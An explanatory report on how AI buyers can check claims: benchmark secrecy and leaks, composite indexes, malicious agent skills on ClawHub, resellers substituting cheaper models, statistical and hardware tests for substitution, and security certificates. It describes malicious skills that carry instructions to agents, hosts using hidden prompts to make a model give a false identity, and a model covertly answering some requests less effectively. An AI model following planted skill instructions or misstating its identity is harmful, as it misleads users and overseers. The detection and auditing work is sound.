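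According to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems, owned them and had the solutions, except for 50 that Epoch was still finishing. OpenAI would get those problems but not their solutions. The contract barred Epoch from publicly naming OpenAI without its permission. Epoch asked for permission before the November announcement but received it only shortly before OpenAI announced o3. The contract allowed Epoch to tell the mathematicians writing the problems that an AI company was the sponsor, and Epoch admitted that it should have done so more systematically.

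Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch apologised and wrote in the LessWrong thread that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the problems. None of this shows that OpenAI broke the agreement, but outsiders who thought secrecy made cheating impossible had been relying on an unwritten promise from one of the companies on the list.

The 50 withheld solutions allow a partial check for memorisation, because a model that had memorised the available answers should do better on the other 250 problems. With so few withheld problems, though, a model that can solve half of them could show a gap of up to about 15 percentage points by chance. The check would therefore catch large-scale memorisation, but such a model could have memorised nearly a third of the available answers without the gap looking suspicious.

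OpenAI had also run the o3 test itself, without Epoch's involvement. Epoch later listed several innocent reasons why its own results might differ, including more computing time and a different selection of problems. *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results* reports a comment by Elliot Glazer, an Epoch mathematician, that OpenAI's results had used far longer reasoning time than ordinary users could get. A buyer of o3 might therefore have received noticeably worse answers than the published score suggested, even if the score was honest.

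Epoch AI promised to disclose funding and data access in future, and its funding page now lists its larger funders and clients. The page lists work for OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Anthropic, including a 2026 audit of FrontierMath's data for OpenAI. Most of Epoch's money comes from grants and donations, including $22.7 million from Coefficient Giving in October 2026, so it probably doesn't depend on any one developer. OpenAI still has exclusive access to part of FrontierMath.

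Developers who pay for a test do not always get a good result. xAI paid Epoch to test Grok 4 in July 2025, and Epoch published a score of 2% on the hardest problems. Epoch had signed no confidentiality agreement and had kept the right to publish whatever it found. The same terms matter when a company pays its own auditor. If the tester discloses them, a buyer can check them without understanding the mathematics.

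### Composite indexes and tests of agents

A composite index combines many tests, so a leak or error in one has less effect on the overall score. One of the most widely used is Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index, described in the company's *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. Version 5.0.1 of the index uses nine tests in four equally weighted categories (knowledge work, coding, science and general).

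Sebastian Raschka, who writes about machine learning, reports that Mistral Large 4 scored 40.6 for knowledge work, 18.9 for coding, 13.0 for science and 31.7 for general ability. Its total score of 26.0 is the average of these. A rival that scored 30 in every category would rank above it, but a firm that only wanted help with office documents might do better with Mistral's model, which would be more than ten points ahead on knowledge work. Equal weights are reasonable for an index that has to serve everyone, but they match few buyers' needs.

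The index mainly tests written English. Artificial Analysis reports speech, other languages and medical conversations separately, so a clinic that records consultations in two languages could learn very little from the index score about how well a model would draft its notes. The company acknowledges that the index may not apply directly to every use, but considers it more useful than any other combined measure.

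Several of the nine tests now measure how models work as agents, which use software tools to carry out a task in many steps instead of answering a single question. These tests are closer to real work but harder to mark. An agent with internet access might find the answers online. It might also reach the goal but do damage in the process, such as emailing the wrong customer. When the task is to write a report, there is no answer key, so another AI model usually judges the result.

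Artificial Analysis has taken precautions against each of these. In its test of long business projects, agents work on a computer with no internet connection. Its office automation test uses 657 tasks that are not public, and an agent gets no credit for a task if it breaks a rule. Panels of three models, one each from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, judge the business projects, so that no single developer's model does all the marking. If each judge favoured its own developer, the panel would cut that advantage to about a third, but Mistral and DeepSeek, which have no judge on the panel, would still get no such advantage.

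Better grading can also change the scores of models that have not changed. In August 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) upgraded its grading models and replaced one test with a newer version. Scores rose slightly, but the ranking stayed largely the same. This suggests that the ranking did not depend much on the details of the grading, but that buyers should not compare scores from different versions of the index.

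### Popularity counts in marketplaces

Small models and add-ons often have no benchmark scores, so people choosing one on a download site look at how many others have downloaded or liked it. They may assume that one of those users has inspected it, but most of those users may have assumed the same. Download and like counts are also easy to fake.

In May 2026, the top trending item on Hugging Face was a copy of a privacy tool that OpenAI had released the month before. The copy contained software that stole passwords and other data. HiddenLayer, a security company, found the malware and reported it to Hugging Face, which removed the copy. According to HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026), the copy collected about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in under 18 hours. Of the accounts that liked it, 657 had names that fit one of two patterns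 typical of automatically generated accounts. The download count was almost certainly inflated too, so it doesn't show how many people installed the copy.

The largest known case involved ClawHub, a public website for add-ons to OpenClaw, an AI agent that became very popular in early 2026. These add-ons, called skills, are mostly written instructions that tell the agent how to do something. According to *ASTELD* (2026), anyone with a week-old account on GitHub, a code-sharing site, could publish one. The security firm Koi Security checked 2,857 skills and found that 341, about 12%, were malicious. Someone who installed ten of these skills at random would have had a 72% chance of getting at least one malicious one.

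Choosing skills by popularity might not have been any safer. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) reports that investigators eventually traced at least 1,184 malicious skills to twelve accounts, and that the attackers inflated download counts and ratings to rank their skills above legitimate ones. According to OpenSourceMalware, a single publisher's skills were downloaded nearly 7,000 times, and some were among the most downloaded on the site.

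Klein and Leffler's theory assumes that a seller who gets caught can't come back under another name. On ClawHub, a publisher could do so after waiting a week. Buyers also couldn't easily tell an honest publisher's good record from a forged one, so the record gave them little reason to prefer that publisher.

By June 2026, ClawHub had 65,175 skills. *After the Party* (Xiong and Zhang, 2026) found that 78% of them had no stars or comments, so even a diligent buyer would usually have found no sign that anyone had looked at them. Of the skills with readable text, 85% mentioned powers such as running commands, using the network or handling passwords. Many useful skills need these powers, but these powers also make a malicious skill more dangerous.

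The most popular tenth of skills received 47% of all downloads. Xiong and Zhang also tested whether download counts and six other simple features predicted which skills would still be on the site three weeks later. None was a reliable predictor, and the relationship with downloads reversed among older skills. Whether a skill stays on the site is only loosely related to its safety, since owners remove harmless skills and moderators miss bad ones.

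ClawHub also shows the results of three automatic security scanners. Their results differed for 38% of the 61,990 skills that all three had checked. Xiong and Zhang had two experienced reviewers examine 180 skills without seeing the scanners' results. Of the skills the reviewers flagged, the best scanner had also flagged 61% and the worst 22%. The sample came from a pool of only 276 skills whose exact files the researchers could recover, and the reviewers flagged anything that deserved a closer look, whether or not it was malicious. Even so, a clean scan is weak grounds for installing a skill that can read a clinic's patient records.

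### From public scores to a firm's own tasks

Published studies that compare public scores with results on firms' own tasks are hard to find. Indirect evidence suggests that large differences in score are more informative than small ones, and that a score is more informative when the test resembles the buyer's work. The model that Singh and colleagues trained on Arena data more than doubled its win rate on similar questions but improved little elsewhere. Maverick's ranking fell after Arena tested the released version, which shows that a ranking can depend heavily on the exact version and settings.

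A buyer could find out more by running a small version of the Arena. The clinic could take 100 recordings, have two tools draft a note for each, and ask doctors to choose the better draft without knowing which tool wrote it. The result would have a margin of error of about ten percentage points, so the clinic could detect a preference for one tool of more than about 60%, equivalent to a gap of 70 points on Arena's scale. It would need more than 1,000 recordings to detect a preference of 53%, the advantage Meta could have gained by luck from 27 variants.

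Public leaderboards can measure such small differences between models because they collect votes from huge numbers of people, but most of those people are not asking for consultation notes. The clinic's own test is much less precise but uses its own patients, accents and specialties. The clinic could use public scores to narrow dozens of models down to two or three, then compare those on its own recordings. If the doctors could not tell them apart after 100 notes, a few points' difference on a leaderboard would be a poor reason to pay more for one of them.

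## Resellers and hosting services: is the model served the model sold?

A clinic that tries two tools on its own recordings and buys the better one still can't be sure that the same model will answer tomorrow. Its vendor rents the model from a cloud company, and some vendors buy from resellers that forward requests to machines they don't own. Any of these companies could serve a different model from the one advertised, a practice called model substitution. *Ventor-QTest* (2026), which proposes a way of testing hosts, notes that the model name on such a service is an unproven claim.

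### How a host gains from substitution

Large models need a lot of expensive memory. Meta's Llama 3.1, for example, comes in versions with 405 billion and 70 billion weights. At two bytes per weight, these take up about 810 and 140 gigabytes, so a host that sold the larger version but ran the smaller would need about a sixth of the memory. A host can also compress a model by storing each weight less precisely, a technique called quantization. Using one byte per weight instead of two cuts the memory in half and usually changes the answers only a little.

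A reseller with no machines of its own can buy access to a cheaper model and serve that instead. *KBF* (Fang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) recorded the prices of 16 models in March 2026, and the most expensive cost 100 times as much as the cheapest for the same amount of input text. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) points out that a host might also switch models without meaning to cheat, redirecting requests because the advertised version is overloaded.

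A customer can't recognise a substitute model from one reply. Output is partly random, so the genuine model gives different answers to the same question, and a decent cheap model often gives the same answer as an expensive one. Asking the model what it is doesn't help much. Cai and colleagues put such questions 500 times each to several models and their compressed versions. The models usually named their family and developer correctly, but fewer than 5% of their answers about size or compression were right. A host can also add a hidden instruction such as "You are LLaMA", and most of the non-LLaMA models tested then often gave the false name. Software trained to recognise models by their writing style did no better than chance at telling a compressed model from the original.

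### The shadow API study

People in China, Russia and Iran can't buy OpenAI's models directly, and many people elsewhere find the official prices too high. Unofficial resellers serve both groups. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) calls these services shadow APIs. An application programming interface (API) lets a customer's software send requests to a model. The operator of a shadow API sells access under its own account and doesn't document where the requests go. The term excludes official channels such as Microsoft's Azure, as well as resellers like OpenRouter that disclose which company handles each request.

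Zhang and colleagues checked the published code of papers from two large AI conferences in 2024 and found that 21 of the 92 projects that used a hosted model went through a shadow API. They then searched for other projects that used the same web addresses, which brought the total to 17 services and 187 papers, 116 of them peer-reviewed. Four of the services had closed by the time of writing. Individuals who gave no verifiable identity ran 15 of the 17, so reputation does very little to restrain these sellers.

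The researchers then examined three popular services in depth, testing eight models on each, for a total of 24 endpoints (an endpoint is one model as sold by one service). To identify the model behind each endpoint, they used LLMmap, a fingerprinting tool that sends prepared questions, turns the replies into a list of numbers and looks for the nearest match in a database of known models. For 11 of the 24 endpoints (45.83%), the nearest match was a model other than the advertised one.

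Some of these failures look like cost-cutting. One service sold GPT-4o-mini, but its replies most resembled those of Qwen2.5-7B, a small model with published weights. Two services sold DeepSeek's reasoning model but seemed to serve its non-reasoning one, and one of them scored 39 percentage points lower on a mathematics competition than the official service. But in four of the 11 failures, the match was a newer or larger model from the same family as the advertised one, which a host is unlikely to choose to save money.

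The two endpoints sold as GPT-5 but fingerprinted as GLM-4-9B are hard to explain. They scored only 2 to 8 points below the official GPT-5 on the same mathematics competition, much closer than a model with nine billion weights should get. GLM-4-9B was the nearest model in the database, but their replies matched it poorly. The services may have sent only some requests to a small model, or the fingerprint may have been wrong.

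The largest drop in quality occurred at endpoints whose fingerprints matched the advertised model every time. On questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam, Google's Gemini-2.5-flash scored 83.82% through the official service and about 37% through each of the three shadow APIs. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the services used the real model but limited its reasoning before answering. The three scores were within a percentage point of each other, which suggests a shared supplier or default setting rather than three separate decisions to cheat.

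Researchers who used these services may have published results about the wrong model, or about the right model with the wrong settings. In one test, the official Gemini-2.5-flash scored 0.90 for harmfulness when attackers tried to make it break its rules, while the versions served through shadow APIs scored about 0.67. A safety researcher who used one of those versions would have thought the official model safer than it was.

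Zhang and colleagues caution that a fingerprint supports, but doesn't prove, the conclusion that a service substituted a model, and that it shows nothing about the operator's intentions. The tests ran from September to December 2025, and the results don't extend to the other 14 services. Several resellers have since begun to display "model verification passed" badges. Even an accurate badge applies only to the replies the service gave during testing.

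### Comparing many replies

Researchers can detect smaller differences by comparing large numbers of replies. An early method came from Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*. The tester sends the same prompts to the host and to a trusted copy of the model, asking for several replies to each, then measures how similar any two replies are by counting the positions at which they have the same character. The distance between the two sets of replies is

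(average similarity within set 1) + (average similarity within set 2) − 2 × (average similarity between the sets).

If both sets come from the same model, replies from different sets should be as similar as replies from the same set, and the distance should be close to zero. The tester shuffles the replies between the two sets many times and recalculates the distance each time to see how far from zero it might be by chance.

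In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues applied this test to four Llama models at nine companies. Of 31 endpoints, 11 gave replies that differed detectably from those of Meta's published weights. Only two of the nine companies had disclosed any change that could affect the replies. Perplexity's version of one small Llama model differed from Meta's original about as much as GPT-3.5 Turbo, an unrelated model, did. Each audit cost less than a dollar. Liang co-founded Together AI, one of the companies that passed every test, but the paper discloses the connection and reports that no host saw the results before publication.

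A host can evade this test by substituting a different model for only some replies. When Cai and colleagues mixed 20% of replies from a compressed model with 80% from the original, the test flagged the mixture no more often than it would have flagged the original alone. A host could also recognise prompts from well-known tests and send only those to the original model.

*Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) describes a test meant to be harder for the host to notice. The tester takes 100 ordinary prompts from real conversations and sends each one once to the host and 100 times to a genuine copy of the model on the tester's own machine. For every reply, the tester calculates how unexpected its words are, on average, given the genuine model's predictions, then ranks the host's reply among the 100 genuine ones. If the host is serving the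 same model, its reply is as likely to rank 5th as 50th or 95th, so across the 100 prompts the ranks should be spread evenly. If too many fall at one end, the host's model differs from the genuine one in some way.

This method did well against complete replacements and hidden instructions that disable a model's safety rules. To measure how well it detected compression, Zhu and colleagues averaged the detection rate over every share of requests sent to the compressed model, from none to all. The average was 39% to 64% for three models compressed to four bits per weight. For eight bits it was 5% to 13%, not much better than the 5% false alarm rate. The test also needs a genuine copy of the model, so it can't check a host that sells GPT or Claude, whose weights are secret.

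### Questions at the edge of a model's knowledge

Fang and colleagues' probes require access only to the developer's official service. They ask about facts, such as the length of a minor river, for which a model gives the same figure every time but other models often give a different one. The figure need not be correct, because a wrong answer identifies a model just as well if the model reliably repeats it. Well-known facts, such as the height of Mount Everest, are unsuitable because almost every model answers correctly, as are very obscure ones, because hardly any model answers consistently.

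The tester asks the genuine model to suggest such facts, then questions it about them repeatedly under slightly different conditions and keeps only the questions it answers consistently. For Claude Opus 4.6, this left 681 questions. When the tester asked them again, 4.3% of the answers differed from the recorded ones. Allowing for chance, the true rate is unlikely to be above about 6.4%. A reseller of this model would fail the test if more than about 8% of its answers differed, because the genuine model would exceed that less than 5% of the time even if its true rate were 6.4%.

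Fang and colleagues tested every pairing of their 16 models in which a reseller might plausibly gain by serving one in place of the other. They detected all 155 substitutions and raised no false alarms in 16 tests of honest endpoints. With so few tests, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 17%. In September 2026, another 28 tests of honest endpoints also produced no false alarms, which lowers the upper limit for all 44 to about 7%.

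They also tried the older methods on endpoints with ordinary set-up differences, such as an instruction to act as a customer support agent or a higher randomness setting. One was IRIS, from *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026), which prompts a model to generate something at random and checks the output for the model's characteristic biases.

| Method | False alarms at honest endpoints | Substitutions detected |
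|---|---|---|
| Comparing output distributions | 29 of 30 | 60 of 60 |
| LLMmap fingerprints | 19 of 30 | 46 of 60 |
| IRIS | 6 of 30 | 48 of 60 |
| Knowledge-boundary probes | 0 of 30 | 60 of 60 |

The inventors of the best-performing method ran this comparison, and Gao and colleagues did not intend their test for cases where the two sides have different settings. But the results cast some doubt on the fingerprints in the shadow API study. Zhang and colleagues checked LLMmap on endpoints they had set up themselves and found a false alarm rate of 3%, or about one false failure in 24. Fang and colleagues found 5 false alarms in 16 tests, even without unusual settings. At that rate, seven or eight of 24 endpoints would fail even if all of them served the advertised model. The true number of substitutions may therefore be well below 11, although the failures that came with a collapse in mathematics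 scores remain convincing.

Fang and colleagues tested 28 endpoints at six resellers with their own method, and seven failed, though two of those were near the threshold. Six of the seven were sold as versions of Claude, including the most expensive model in the study, as one would expect if resellers substitute cheaper models where that saves them the most money. None of the six endpoints sold as GPT-5.4 failed. The researchers don't know what caused the failures.

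It is unclear whether paying more helps. Zhang and colleagues found no relationship between a shadow API's prices and how much accuracy it lost, but 24 endpoints are too few to rule one out. Fang and colleagues compared the cheap and expensive tiers that seven resellers offered for the same Claude model. Claude Opus 4.6 failed at five resellers on the cheap tier but at only one on the expensive tier. That fits the theory that a seller needs a price premium to stay honest, but it could also mean that these resellers openly sell two grades of service under one name.

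### How many questions it takes

Customers who only want to know whether they are getting worse answers can give the host questions with known answers and count the mistakes. One question provides very little evidence. Suppose a customer thinks there is a 10% chance that a reseller has replaced a model that gets 83.8% of medical questions right with one that gets 37% right. One wrong answer should raise that estimate to about 30%, while one correct answer should lower it to about 5%.

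For a proper test, let *p*₀ be the genuine model's known score and *p*₁ the score the host actually delivers. The number of questions needed is roughly

*n* = ((1.645√(*p*₀(1 − *p*₀)) + 0.842√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁))) / (*p*₀ − *p*₁))².

The 1.645 limits the chance of accusing an honest host to 5%, and the 0.842 gives an 80% chance of catching a dishonest one. If the host sends a fifth of requests to the 37% model, its overall score falls to 74.5% and the customer needs about 110 questions. If the substitute is only two percentage points worse than the genuine model, the overall score falls by 0.4 points and the customer needs about 53,000 questions.

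| Requests sent to the substitute | Substitute's score | Extra wrong answers per 1,000 | Questions needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 37% | 468 | 8 |
| One in five | 37% | 94 | 110 |
| All | 81.8% | 20 | 2,200 |
| One in five | 81.8% | 4 | 53,000 |

If the clinic had to mark its own drafts instead, at five minutes each, 110 would take about nine hours and 53,000 would take about 4,400 hours. The clinic would also need more than two years to produce 53,000 drafts. These figures apply only if it already knows the genuine model's score. If it had to measure that too, it would need about 230 questions at each service instead of 110 at one.

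The substitutions that are hardest to detect this way also reduce average accuracy the least. Four extra mistakes in 1,000 might not matter much to a clinic, but they could matter a great deal if they were all missed drug allergies. The host profits either way because it charges for the better model while running a cheaper one.

Knowledge-boundary probes are more efficient because they leave out questions that both models would answer identically. Fang and colleagues produced 3,696 questions for six models for $7.07. Checking GPT-6 Astra, the most expensive model they tried, costs about $0.67, so a vendor could test its host weekly for about $35 a year. Vendors can therefore cheaply raise the chance of catching a complete substitution, which gives hosts more reason to be honest.

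Partial substitution remains harder to detect. Fang and colleagues could detect it 95% of the time only when the host sent at least 15% to 34% of requests to a cheap substitute, or 22% to 55% to one of similar quality. The probes test whether the host is serving the right model, so they may not detect a cut in that model's reasoning time, which may have happened with Gemini-2.5-flash. A vendor worried about both substitution and reduced reasoning would need to use the probes and some questions from its own work.

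### Differences with innocent causes

A host may fail one of these tests without doing anything wrong. Zhu and colleagues found that the output-distribution test always flagged a version of Mistral hosted by Hugging Face, while their own test did not. Hugging Face was omitting the space at the start of each reply, which shifted every character by one position. When the researchers restored the space, the output-distribution test mostly stopped flagging the model.

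Honest hosts of the same open model can also differ in more important ways. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026) says hosts may compress the model, retrain it slightly, add safety filters, rewrite prompts or change the default settings. Some of the paper's authors are from the company whose service supplied the data. *DiFR* (2025) compared four hosts of a small Llama model with a reference copy. Groq's version was very close to the reference, and the versions from Hyperbolic, Cerebras and DeepInfra were further from it. Heavy compression could explain such a gap, as could a different way of splitting text into pieces or marking where the user's message begins. Cai and colleagues found that hosted models never exactly reproduced the output of the researchers' own copies, even with randomness switched off.

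A detectable difference may also have no effect on quality. The measures of deviation in *Ventor-QTest* were only weakly related to how well hosted versions of DeepSeek answered graduate-level science questions. A failed test is therefore a good reason to ask the host what it has changed, but not enough to accuse it of fraud.

Developers can degrade their own models by accident. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes faults that affected Claude in August and September 2025. From 5 August, about 0.8% of requests for Claude Sonnet 4 went to servers meant for very long documents and got worse answers. A routine change on 29 August increased the share, which peaked at 16% during one hour on 31 August. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message to the company's programming tool go to the wrong servers. Some had many, because later messages in a conversation tended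 to go to the same servers as the first. Another fault occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers.

Users complained from early August, but Anthropic did not begin the investigation that found the faults until late in the month. Its own tests had missed the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes, and its privacy rules limited which conversations engineers could read. By the formula above, a test on which the model normally scored 84% would have needed about 19,000 questions to reveal the fault in its early stage, when it affected 0.8% of requests, even if every misdirected request had produced a wrong answer.

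Anthropic also stated that it never reduces quality because of demand or server load. Customers can't verify this, because an accidental fault and a deliberate cut in quality could look the same from outside. The company's account is more believable because it is so detailed and embarrassing, but customers had to wait until September to read it.

### When the developer reroutes requests

A company can also announce that it will sometimes serve a different model. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it said that the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 would answer requests on some sensitive topics, such as cybersecurity. It expected this to happen in fewer than 5% of sessions on average and warned that its filters would sometimes catch harmless requests. Customers could see when the switch happened, so they could at least allow for it.

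Anthropic treated requests to help develop advanced AI models differently. As Willison (2026) noted, the long technical document published with Fable 5 disclosed that safeguards for these requests "will not be visible to the user". The model would still answer, but less effectively. A test of the model's identity would have found nothing wrong, since customers were still getting Fable 5. They could have learned of the change by reading the document, but otherwise could only have suspected it from the quality of the answers.

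Some of them did read it, and AI researchers and developers accused the company of "secret sabotage", according to Goldman (2026) in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*. Within about two days of the launch, Anthropic apologised and promised that these requests would also visibly fall back to Opus 4.8 (WinBuzzer, 2026). Public criticism worked unusually quickly because Anthropic had put the policy in writing. If Anthropic had kept it secret, customers would have had to infer it from slightly worse answers in one specialised field.

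Visible rerouting still causes problems for customers. A later Anthropic filter flagged harmless requests more often during routine programming. Customers can now turn off automatic switching, so that a blocked conversation pauses until they edit the message or choose another model. Anthropic charges for some blocked requests, including those its biology filter stops, even if the model has produced no output. It says this discourages organised attempts to get around its safeguards.

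### Undisclosed base models

A buyer can get the product it ordered without knowing whose model it is built on. In March 2026, Cursor, which makes a popular programming tool, released a model called Composer 2. According to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026), users noticed references to Kimi, a model from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, and pressed Cursor for an explanation. Cursor then confirmed that it had built Composer 2 on Kimi K2.5, whose weights are public. Lee Robinson of Cursor said that only about a quarter of the computing used to train the final model had gone into the Kimi base, and the rest into Cursor's own training.

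Customers who paid for Composer 2 got Composer 2, so this was not model substitution. The model also seems to have been capable for its price. The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model* (2026) reported that it scored 61.3 on Cursor's own benchmark, compared with 58.2 for Claude Opus 4.6, which cost about ten times as much. A buyer who cared only about results might reasonably not mind where the model came from.

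Other buyers also have reasons to want to know which model a product is built on. A company might have a rule against Chinese models, or might learn of a flaw in Kimi K2.5 and need to find every product that could have inherited it. Because a model could contain a hidden backdoor, buyers may also care who did the early training as well as who sells the result. A competing developer could also build on a published model, remove the obvious references to it and never be asked where its own model came from.

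Cursor has since been more open. It described in a paper how it trained Composer 2, and *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* explains that it used the same approach for Composer 2.5, again starting from Kimi K2.5. It has not disclosed the data it used for further pretraining and fine-tuning.

### Hardware attestation

Testing a model's replies can provide only probabilistic evidence for or against substitution. Hardware attestation is meant to provide direct evidence by having a secure chip sign a record of the software and model it is running.

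The chip keeps a protected area of memory that the host's own staff can't read or alter. As the software and weights load into it, the chip calculates a hash of each, a short code that changes if even one weight changes. It signs the hashes with a secret key from the manufacturer. The customer checks the signature, then compares the hashes with those published for the advertised model. If the host has loaded a compressed version, the hashes won't match. The customer's encrypted connection also has to end inside the protected area, because otherwise the host could show a signature from one machine and answer requests from another.

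Customers then no longer have to rely on the host's honesty, but they do have to trust the manufacturer, as Cai and colleagues point out. They also need a reliable source for the correct hashes. Anyone can calculate these from an open model's published weights, but a closed model's developer has to supply them, so customers learn only that the host is running the file the developer approved. The signature covers settings such as the limit on reasoning only if the chip measures them. It doesn't show how good the model is or whether the developer trained it safely.

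The protection slows the model modestly. Cai and colleagues ran a small Llama model on one Nvidia H100 chip, with and without the protection. For a single user, it cut output from 117 to 99 tokens (pieces of words) a second, or about 15%. With 64 requests at once, which is closer to how a commercial host works, it cut output by less than 3%, although the first word took 16% longer to arrive. The slowdown might be different for a large model spread over many chips.

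Nvidia builds the feature into its Hopper and Blackwell chips, and AMD and Intel have similar ones for general-purpose processors. But a host has to switch it on, use software that outsiders can inspect and let customers check the signatures. In 2025, Cai and colleagues considered the main barrier to be that hosts must have the right equipment and be willing to use it.

Other proposals also need the host's help. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) has the host record intermediate results as the model works, so that a customer can recompute a randomly chosen part inside secure hardware and compare the results. *IMMACULATE* (2026) uses a similar method to check randomly selected requests. In *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) propose that a trusted auditor train each model to favour a secret set of words in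 the summaries of its reasoning, then look for those words later. If the host produced the summary and the answer separately, that test wouldn't show which model wrote the answer. Purely mathematical proofs wouldn't need special hardware, but Gao and colleagues cite an early system that took 41 minutes to prove one prediction by a small image model.

A dishonest host can refuse to take part in any of these checks. If most hosts offered attestation, refusing would look suspicious, but while few do, customers can infer almost nothing from a refusal. Large buyers could change that by making attestation a condition of purchase.

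The clinic would still have to rely on its vendor to check the signatures, because it connects to the vendor's software and never to the machine that runs the model. The vendor's SOC 2 report, an accountant's report on its security controls, would not normally show which model wrote the clinic's notes.

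## Security certificates and trust seals

A SOC 2 report is often the first document a business buyer asks an AI vendor for, though it wouldn't show the clinic which model writes its notes. Purchasing teams at large companies demand one and stop asking questions once they have it, according to Corporate Compliance Insights. In June 2026, Scytale, which sells help with obtaining these reports, sent an LED truck around New York during Tech Week to warn start-ups that they were losing sales without one (Constantin, 2026, *While tech week talks AI, Scytale is talking about what’s actually killing deals*). Scytale profits from that worry, but a vendor that can't close a sale without the report does have a reason to get one as quickly and cheaply as possible.

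### What the examiners look at

The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) writes the criteria for SOC 2, which cover security and, if the vendor chooses, availability, confidentiality, privacy and "processing integrity". The vendor sets its own controls to meet these criteria, such as a rule that a second engineer reviews every change to the software. An independent accounting firm then examines the controls. A Type I report gives the firm's opinion on whether the controls were suitably designed on a particular date. A Type II report also covers whether the vendor followed them over a period, usually three to twelve months.

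The accountants normally check a sample of cases. Suppose the vendor made 200 software changes during the period and the accountants look at 25 of them. If 20 of the 200 went out without a review, the sample has about a 94% chance of including at least one of those 20. If only two did, the chance is less than a quarter. As with the clinic's drafts, sampling is much more likely to catch common faults than rare ones.

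Many buyers also ask for certificates under two international standards, and a newer scheme covers AI agents.

| | SOC 2 | ISO/IEC 27001 | ISO/IEC 42001 | AIUC-1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who writes the criteria | AICPA | The international standards bodies ISO and IEC | ISO and IEC | Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company |
| Who examines | An accounting firm | A certification body | A certification body | An approved auditor |
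| What they examine | Controls over a particular service | How a company manages information security | How a company manages its AI | An AI agent and the safeguards around it |
| Evidence | Samples of records for each control | Documents, interviews and sampled records | The same, including the company's assessments of its AI's risks | Records, plus attempts to make the agent misbehave |
| What the buyer gets | A long report with an opinion and test results | A short certificate, valid for three years with yearly checks | The same | A certificate, renewed yearly |

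The first three would not normally involve comparing the clinic's notes with its recordings. ISO/IEC 42001 is about AI, but it sets requirements for how a company runs its AI work, such as deciding who is responsible for a system and assessing whom it might harm. A vendor could keep its certificate even if its tool left an allergy out of one draft in 100, as long as the vendor had followed a reasonable procedure for finding and handling such errors. The certificate is somewhat useful to the clinic, since a vendor with no such procedure would probably make more errors, but the clinic can't learn from it how many errors there are.

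A document can also cover less than a buyer assumes. An ISO certificate might cover one product or one office. A vendor's SOC 2 report usually leaves out the controls of the cloud company and the model's developer, so the clinic would need a separate report on each. All of these reports may be good and still not cover what the clinic is worried about, such as whether the developer keeps copies of what patients said.

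AIUC-1 comes closer to what the clinic wants to know, because testers try to make the agent leak data or invent answers. The results still depend on which attacks the testers choose, and the agent may change before the next tests. The company behind the standard also arranges insurance for certified agents, which could give it a reason to be strict.

### Conformity assessment under the EU AI Act

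Under the European Union's AI Act, the provider of a "high-risk" AI system must show that the system itself meets requirements on matters such as accuracy, data quality and human oversight before selling it in the EU. For most high-risk uses listed in the Act, including hiring, education and credit scoring, providers assess their own systems, sign a declaration and attach the CE mark found on toys and electrical goods. An outside examiner, called a notified body, must help assess some biometric systems and AI in products that already need outside approval, such as many medical devices.

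The clinic's tool would probably not count as high-risk if it only drafted notes. If it also suggested diagnoses, it would probably be a medical device that needed a notified body's approval. The general-purpose model inside it is subject to separate legal requirements and doesn't go through conformity assessment.

The Act, as the EU adopted it in 2024, applied these requirements to the listed uses from 2 August 2026 and to regulated products from 2 August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay, and the European Parliament and the member states have since backed new dates of 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for regulated products. A vendor that advertises itself as "AI Act compliant" in 2026 is therefore mostly describing its own preparations. A CE mark will look much the same whether an outsider or only the provider examined the system, so buyers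 will have to find out which.

### How a seal can attract the wrong sellers

A certificate is informative if it is harder for careless vendors to get than for careful ones. Suppose a certificate would bring a vendor $30,000 in extra profit. A careful vendor, whose records are already in order, can get it for $10,000 in fees and staff time. A careless one would first have to spend another $40,000 repairing its security. If the examiner checks properly, only the careful vendor will apply. But if the examiner accepts documents that anyone could copy, the careless vendor can skip the repairs and apply too.

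Companies that hold a certificate that is easy to get may be less trustworthy than average, an effect economists call adverse selection. A well-known, careful company gains little from a seal because customers already trust it, while an obscure or disreputable one may gain a lot.

Edelman (2009), in *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications*, tested whether less trustworthy websites were more likely to obtain trust seals. TRUSTe, then the best-known issuer of privacy seals, let sites display its logo if they met its rules. Visitors could not easily tell whether a site would send them junk mail or infect their computer, but a company called SiteAdvisor had built software to check. It gave each site's sign-up form a different email address and counted the messages that arrived. It also installed the programs each site offered on separate virtual computers, which it then scanned for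 spyware.

Edelman compared these results with TRUSTe's membership list for about half a million of the most visited sites. Of the 924 sites with a TRUSTe seal, 50 (5.4%) were untrustworthy, compared with 13,148 (2.5%) of the 528,457 sites without one.

These counts also show whether the seal should have reassured a visitor. By Bayes' rule, the chance that a site with a seal is trustworthy is

*P*(trustworthy | seal) = *P*(seal | trustworthy) × *P*(trustworthy) / *P*(seal).

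A site with the seal is more likely to be trustworthy than sites in general only if trustworthy sites are more likely than untrustworthy ones to have the seal. About 0.17% of trustworthy sites had it, compared with 0.38% of untrustworthy ones, so a visitor who knew nothing else about a site should have trusted it slightly less on seeing the seal.

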